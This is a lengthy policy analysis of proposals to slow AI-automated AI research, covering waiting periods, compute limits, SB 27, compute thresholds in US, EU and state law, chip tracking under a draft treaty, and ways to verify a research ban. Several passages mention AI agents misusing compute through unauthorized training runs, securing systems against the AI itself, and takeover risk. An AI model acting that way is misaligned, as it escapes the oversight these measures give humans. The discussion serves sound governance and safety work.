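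Two weeks is also little time to learn about a new model. METR needed eleven weeks for its study of Anthropic's research, slightly longer than a 75-day wait.

Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland's group estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland himself thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

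To enforce a wait, an agency would have to know when each model finished training, how much better it was than the last one, and which models were doing the research. All three are open to dispute, especially if the company improves its models a little every day. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's version lets safety and security staff use a new model at once. Some of what they learn could also make models more capable. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors. The agency would therefore need reliable accounts of compute to enforce even a rule about dates.

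### Limits on compute for research

With such accounts, a government could also limit the research directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including the code, data and models involved and the person or AI agent that started it. Each company would sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not. It would publish the totals for each group, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. A law or an agreement could then cap the share of compute used for research that makes AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

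In an announcement of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This is the only estimate here that meets Amodei's standard. But Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that the time should be used to arrange something more lasting.

Better software would gradually undo the limit. Cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute leaves it with about three tenths of its former research compute. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the company could do as much research as before after about eight months. The cut would slow those efficiency gains, so the recovery would probably take longer, but the company could shorten it by buying more chips, because 20% of a larger fleet is more compute.

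The sorting is the weak point because the company does the first round itself, and an experiment on how to monitor agents may also show how to make them more useful. The company could also move research to outside chips or train on its customers' conversations with the model. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat their basic method, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% limit could be using 21%.

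The proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid much of the sorting. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was genuine, because the company would publish nearly all of the code and results from it. The company would have little reason to pass off valuable capability research as safety research, since its rivals could read it.

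### Limits on how much better AI may get

A government could instead limit how fast models improve, for example by letting a company's best internal model gain only a set number of points a year on an index that combines many tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest using such an index to adjust compute limits, and keeping some of the tests secret so that companies can't prepare for them. Government testers or approved outsiders would need access to unreleased models.

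A cap on AI progress would directly address what people fear, but nobody can yet measure progress well enough to enforce one, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows. A company also can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it. If the model exceeded the cap, the company could promise not to use it, but the weights would still exist and someone could steal them.

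OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on the same day as Amodei. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that their proposal gave the government no role and described no means of enforcement. OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

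Amodei would have an agency stop the training or use of any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had also considered limits on compute, but he now prefers tying the limit to safety because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers compute limits for the time being. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can judge safety reliably. If not, companies could easily be rewarded for producing more persuasive paperwork rather than safer models.

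### Safety measures before internal use

A government could also require specific safeguards before a company lets AI do its research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short list, drawn up after a two-day workshop with 20 specialists. Its contributors come from American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, so it shows some common ground between rival countries. The paper starts from a 2024 statement by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But nobody had settled whether a person who clicks to accept thousands of changes made by an agent has approved them in the sense the statement requires.

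According to the paper, people must still understand how the company trains and tests its models, and how it knows they are safe. The company also needs tools to catch agents that misuse its compute, for example by starting an unauthorized training run. Both should be in place before agents automate most of the research. The paper defines that point as when losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers.

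Two more safeguards should be ready before AI can improve itself to catastrophic levels within about a year, with little human help and limited compute. The first is for developers to tell their governments quickly about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. The second is for them to secure their software against both spies and the AI itself. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

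These thresholds were meant as aids to discussion, so they would need work before an agency could enforce them. A maximum level of risk looks like a simpler alternative. Lifland and colleagues give the example of allowing a company to create no more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which still adds up to about 11% over a year. Independent assessors would also have to agree on the probability of an event that has never happened, and a careless or malicious government could choose assessors who gave the answer it wanted.

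### Power to stop a particular job

A narrower power would let officials stop one training run or group of agents while the rest of the company kept working. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues also suggest new legal powers for rapid intervention. Inspectors inside the company would probably raise the alarm, and an agency would decide whether to stop the work. The logs Dean and Larsen propose would help by recording which agent started a job and what further jobs it launched.

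The main difficulty is acting quickly enough. AI agents can do a great deal of work during a legal dispute, and a company might restart much the same project under another name. Officials might also hesitate to stop a training run that had already taken months and a lot of money. A strict legal procedure would slow the government further, but the June export order showed the risks of acting without one. One solution would be an emergency stop that lapsed after a few days unless the agency justified it to a court or an independent panel.

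### Regulatory capture and the fear of China

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic helped to design the rules it recommends, already follows some of them and could afford the costs more easily than a smaller rival.

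But the details don't fit the charge very well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a startup well behind it could catch up while the leaders waited. The rules also wouldn't shield Anthropic from other laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

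Sacks proposes instead that companies slow down on their own. In September he argued that product liability should discipline them and that the government should not create an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Lawsuits are a useful threat once a product has hurt someone. They are less useful when a company uses a model only for research, because there are no customers to sue, and they come too late if the harm is a loss of control.

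The fear of losing to China is harder to answer. Amodei himself rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would use up about four of those months. Their estimate suggests that the United States could wait without losing its lead, but also that the wait would do little for safety.

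Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can slow frontier AI development without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI does more of the research, extra chips increasingly act as extra researchers. This advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies did not. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy or steal. The size of this effect depends on how much China relies on copying, which is unsettled.

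Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is that he thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume slowly if that failed. Unlike slowing research at home for a few months, a deal would require ways for each state to check on the other.

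Washington had shown little interest in either course. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" there, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that the November plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh says Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need President Trump's signature.

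### Calls to limit self-improvement now

Many civil-society groups think the companies' proposals are too weak. On September 24, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, called for limits on recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. More than 20 organizations signed it. They object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to agree on a common threshold that independent experts can verify, but did not say where it should be.

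The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants governments to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) cites a similar appeal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. The institute took Anthropic's June report on self-improvement as a sign that the company was considering a pause. But in his November essay, Amodei rules out a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

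By then the Future of Life Institute had turned against Anthropic. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) contrasts the company's warnings with the filing for its share sale, which disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. It also accuses Anthropic of abandoning an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. These facts are a good reason not to rely on voluntary limits. They are weaker evidence against the plan itself, since a company that can't be trusted to slow down on its own needs a law that requires it to.

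For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a developer crossed them, but almost all favored measures to make the research more transparent.

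The interview sample is small and probably not typical. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed some participants' views. Still, their agreement on transparency is useful, because nearly every form of pacing depends on transparency.

### A bill in California

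On December 8, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Starting April 1, 2027, it would limit research compute and impose a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring groups, think the two measures work well together. The compute limit would slow research at once, and the wait would matter more after AI has taken over the research. During the wait, the company could still test the model, use it for safety work and sell it to customers, so the public might get to examine it first.

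The bill does not specify the size of the compute limit or the length of the wait. Companies would have to publish their compute figures, but independent checks would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect. The limits would not apply to startups that rent a company's models, so the company could leave some of the research to them.

The largest gap is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and only developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already do better research than the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. A company could therefore obey the waiting rule and still use its newest small models to build the next large one.

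## How does a rule that watches only large projects work?

SB 27 would apply only to large models and large spenders, and most other rules for advanced AI also depend on size. To apply such a rule, a regulator only needs to know how much hardware or money a project uses, which is usually much easier to find out than what the project is trying to do.

### Why regulators use size

Training a leading model takes far more hardware than most organizations own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The same chips would need two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's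 SB 53. Finishing in three months would take about 13,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $400 million.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (the processors themselves). Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can monitor these suppliers can observe the production of nearly all new AI chips.

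Training is also easier to watch than inference. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a copy of the finished model can run on just a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so a government can start looking for big training runs there.

A high threshold exempts students, hospitals and most startups. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But they also acknowledged that these companies' models might become catastrophically dangerous, and that the state might then need another law.

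Finally, a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, though nobody can know that early what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act uses this early estimate of size by requiring a company to notify the regulator within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold or learning that it will, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out.

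### Runs, clusters and companies

A threshold on a training run applies to the total operations used to make a model. Under SB 53, that total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material modifications. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing a run into stages, and a model trained a little further every day may eventually exceed it. But the definition does not mention the experiments that produced the training method, or inference by any AI agents that helped with the research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether thresholds should count only the initial training or also later training and inference.

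A cluster threshold is based on how fast a group of connected chips can work, so an inspector can check it by counting chips, even idle ones. Deciding which chips belong together is harder, since an owner could otherwise stay under the threshold by spreading them over several rooms. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them are faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Their limit also covers the chips' total memory, to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters.

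Training and cluster thresholds can support each other. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because 16 of these chips would need two years to complete a run of the banned size.

Company thresholds depend on money. California and New York impose most of their duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. SB 27 would instead base its threshold on spending on frontier research. New York's original RAISE Act also set a spending threshold for individual models, covering a model made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. Legislators later repealed that version.

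Revenue is easy to check, but it may have little to do with what a company is building. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report when it releases the model, and must report serious incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore avoid the duties most relevant to self-improving AI.

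### The lines in law and in the draft treaty

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first federal thresholds for training runs and computing clusters in October 2023. The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California, New York and, most recently, Illinois have since passed their own laws. Illinois's thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

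| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training run above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second | Report of the cluster's location and total computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
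| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, and a presumption of "systemic risk" that brings duties to assess and reduce it | In force |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Basic report on release; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| California SB 53 | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
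| New York RAISE Act | The same two lines as California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to the same two lines | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Proposal |
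| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Cluster above 16 H100 equivalents | Must be in a declared and monitored facility | Proposal |

The three state laws mostly require disclosure, and none sets a size above which training must stop. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends requiring disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

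New York's law comes closest to a license. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement need only identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, unless the state asks for more. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Other violations can cost up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenders, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). That article describes the law as already in effect when registration opened in November, but the statute gives January 1, 2027, as the effective date.

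In Europe, a model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company can argue that it doesn't, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The draft treaty's ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned its development. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships were so low that the naval powers had to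 scrap dozens of existing vessels.

Others who want a ban would set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One of the four is the treaty by Scher and colleagues, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Of the other three, one would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two would ban it only above 10^27, a thousand times the treaty's limit. Negotiators could therefore agree in principle on a compute limit and still disagree about whether it should affect any existing model.

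### Following the chips

California mostly relies on developers to work out whether they have crossed the threshold. Rival states would want to verify each other's claims, so the draft treaty tries to track chips from the factory to the computing jobs they run. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared ones, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules.

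Under the treaty, inspectors would track each AI chip from the making of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared data center. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Sales would normally be allowed to member states and refused to other countries. The rules for chip-making equipment would be stricter, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing new ones.

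No international system tracks AI chips, but manufacturers have sales records, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A government could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because they may leave no reliable paperwork. China is also developing its own supply chain, and foreign inspectors could monitor it only with China's consent.

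Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit and put them in declared facilities. It would give the treaty's technical body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

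The revoked US order required owners to report very large clusters, but none of the laws in the table that are now in force does. An honest government could build a register of these clusters from sales records, building permits and compulsory declarations. Checking another country's register is harder. Satellite images can reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. These figures come from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

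A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need a data center just large enough for satellites to find, but one of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 1,300 H100s, which could fit in an unremarkable building. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could start with the largest clusters and work down. They compare this to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect.

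Cloud companies could report any customer whose chip use approached a threshold. This would help identify developers who train models on rented chips, who wouldn't appear in a register of chip owners. The companies know who pays for their chips and how many each customer uses, and they commonly collect some information about what the chips are doing. But a customer might avoid being reported by dividing a large job among several providers.

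In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. Only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks by compute providers. Barnett would rely more on cloud companies, restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent instead. That would keep most chips in a few large buildings, but it would also make many researchers dependent on a few large companies.

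The draft treaty would require a developer to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute before a training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. To protect trade secrets and personal information, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

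Scher and colleagues point to several precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. American slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. None of the AI laws in the table puts inspectors in data centers. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but these may not involve counting chips. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes them as checks on whether a company complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks.

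The draft treaty would let people continue to use existing AI models, so inspectors would have to tell whether a data center was running those models or training new ones. In large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, which requires very fast connections. When a trained model answers a question, a small group of chips can do the work by itself. Inspectors could connect these groups with slow cables, so that the data center could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model. They could also measure power use and network traffic, or have the operator declare each job and then rerun a sample to check the results.

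Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because a model generates a huge number of attempts at a problem between updates to its weights, and generating them is inference. Chips with built-in monitoring might eventually help. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that versions able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Barnett wrote in 2026 that the work still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the treaty would require the chips to be switched off. That would work, but the owner would also lose the chips' legitimate uses.

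Even perfect monitoring of this kind would not show whether AI was automating research, because research agents and customer chatbots both run on inference. Scher and colleagues thought that AI models in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, and that a treaty could therefore focus on training. Barnett argues that once a model can automate AI research, governments must also monitor inference, including on clusters much smaller than those needed for training.

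### A first filter

A common objection is that compute is a poor measure of ability. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models because one has better data or methods. A model can also do better on hard problems if it runs for longer, without any more training compute. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

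Supporters of thresholds reply that compute only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Regulators can then use tests and other evidence to decide what to do about each one. The European system works roughly this way, because a company can contest the result if its model is less capable than its size suggests.

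Using a compute threshold only to select models for review is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. At worst, the company has to do some unnecessary paperwork. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because officials may never look at a model below the threshold. They can lower the threshold, but then they have more models to examine. This reasoning also gives little support to a ban based on compute alone, since the threshold then decides the outcome and nobody reviews the case unless the regulator grants an exception. The draft treaty does allow exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

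Legislators can also allow thresholds to change. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes. In Europe, *Article 51* of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Only the treaty's procedure looks fast enough for a period in which the pace of AI progress doubles within months.

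### Triggers based on ability or on the company

SB 53 includes criteria that are useful for comparing the alternatives. Officials who review the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell in advance if it applies to them, how simple that question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can estimate it from a company's chips and electricity use, but need access to records for an exact figure.

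A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would be better aimed, because governments care about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training this way. But it has the same drawbacks as a cap on AI progress. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and nobody can precisely measure how far AI has automated research. Testers may also miss an ability.

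These problems matter less if crossing a compute threshold triggers capability tests. A regulator could require tests of every model above the threshold and set stricter rules for those that can do advanced research. But the regulator would also need grounds for testing smaller models, such as a report from an employee or unusually good results on a public benchmark.

A company trigger is the simplest kind because officials already know who the leading developers are, and a company can tell from its accounts whether a law applies. It could also cover everything a company does, including small experiments and the use of AI agents outside large training runs. But it would miss a new competitor until that company's revenue or spending passed the threshold, and it would be hard to apply to a secret government laboratory. A spending threshold would catch a laboratory with no customers sooner than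 a revenue threshold, although officials would have to decide which costs count as AI research.

A government could also combine the two by using compute to identify the companies and resident inspectors to supervise all of their AI research, which is a very different job from counting chips.

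## Could the research itself be banned, and could a ban be checked?

Inspectors who supervise a company's research need rules to enforce. The strictest would forbid some of the research outright, however few chips it used. The most detailed plan for such a ban is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would limit the size of training runs and also restrict research into better AI methods and chips.

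Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to developing superintelligence. Much of the detailed work on checking a research ban comes from this institute, so the main judgments about whether such checks are feasible come from people who want a ban.

### Why chip limits may not be enough

If a treaty limits only compute, better methods will gradually undo the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in five years the 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored will be able to do what takes almost 3,900 today. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, the same change would take about 16 months.

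States could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another jump like that. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

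Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to delay AI by more than a few months. A government that wants only a short delay therefore has much less reason to ban research.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would restrict research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The restricted research includes training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, and ways to train a model across many sites outside monitored facilities. It also includes designs for faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to make AI chips. A data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide.

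A new international office would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" research if they let the office monitor and review it. "Prohibited" research would be illegal, and states would also have to stop people from funding, teaching, hosting or publishing it. Each state would set penalties and provide a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

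Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities, but it is often hard to predict whether it will. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and a reviewer at the time could reasonably have approved it as a specific application. Safety research would be as hard to classify under a ban as under a limit on research compute.

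The office could change which research is banned as it learned more. That makes sense for a fast-moving science but is awkward for criminal law, since people need to know beforehand what is illegal. A broader ban would be clearer, but it would stop more harmless work. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

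### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could give states confidence in a ban. They fall into four groups according to what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk groups; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; clear orders from national leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
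| Declared organizations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on the use of chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records that inspectors can request; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what AI models are asked to do and what they produce; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limits on which models a chip can run |
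| Spread of research-capable AI (3) | Preventing the development of models that can automate AI research; preventing the spread of such models; keeping algorithms and data secret |

Scher does not say exactly which research to ban. This makes the list hard to assess, because a ban would be much easier to check under some definitions than others.

For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the rewards would need another source of funding. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

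Inspectors could also interview researchers about their work since the ban, or search files for records of forbidden experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No state has ever demanded one.

The draft AI treaty would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours and allow up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year. However, an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve every inspection unanimously. The two countries best able to run a secret project could therefore each block inspections of their own sites.

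Declared organizations would include companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which could keep selling access to their existing models but would have to stop frontier research. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside them, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An AI system could also search a company's code, experiment logs and research documents for new training methods, and report possible violations without showing the company's secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would still need proof that the system had received all the records and was competent and honest.

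A cheaper check would require five or more employees from different parts of a company to regularly sign statements that they knew of no forbidden research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already makes American executives certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks such statements would not work against a highly competent adversary. Testers could also look for models that had improved more than the permitted compute and methods would explain, which would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

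On declared chips, inspectors could review the code for each large training run and look for methods unknown before the ban. A secret group might develop a method on a small cluster, but it would probably need a much larger one to train a powerful model. If inspectors monitored nearly all the large clusters, the group would have trouble using the method. Scher considers this kind of code review especially valuable.

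Inspectors could also have software scan AI models' requests and outputs for signs of AI research. Companies already scan for other forbidden uses and could add AI research fairly easily. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software was scanning everything. Another option is to restrict chips to approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has a poor record.

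The last group is meant to keep research-capable AI from existing or spreading. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and caps the model's score on tests of AI research skill. Such a rule would probably also make models worse at programming, one of their most profitable uses. For models that already exist, states could restrict the release of weights. The closest precedent is from 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods.

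Prevention looks harder now than when Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025. States that signed it today would have to contain models that already do part of the research at leading companies.

### How many researchers would a ban affect?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 contributors credited on six recent models and allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. Far fewer may be essential. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

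Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions of people know the basics of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier research.

States could plausibly keep track of that many people, and could also pay them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, funded peaceful research by former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing. But over a long ban, other people could learn to do the research.

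Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave a field that had become illegal. The figure has no data behind it, and Scher calls it speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

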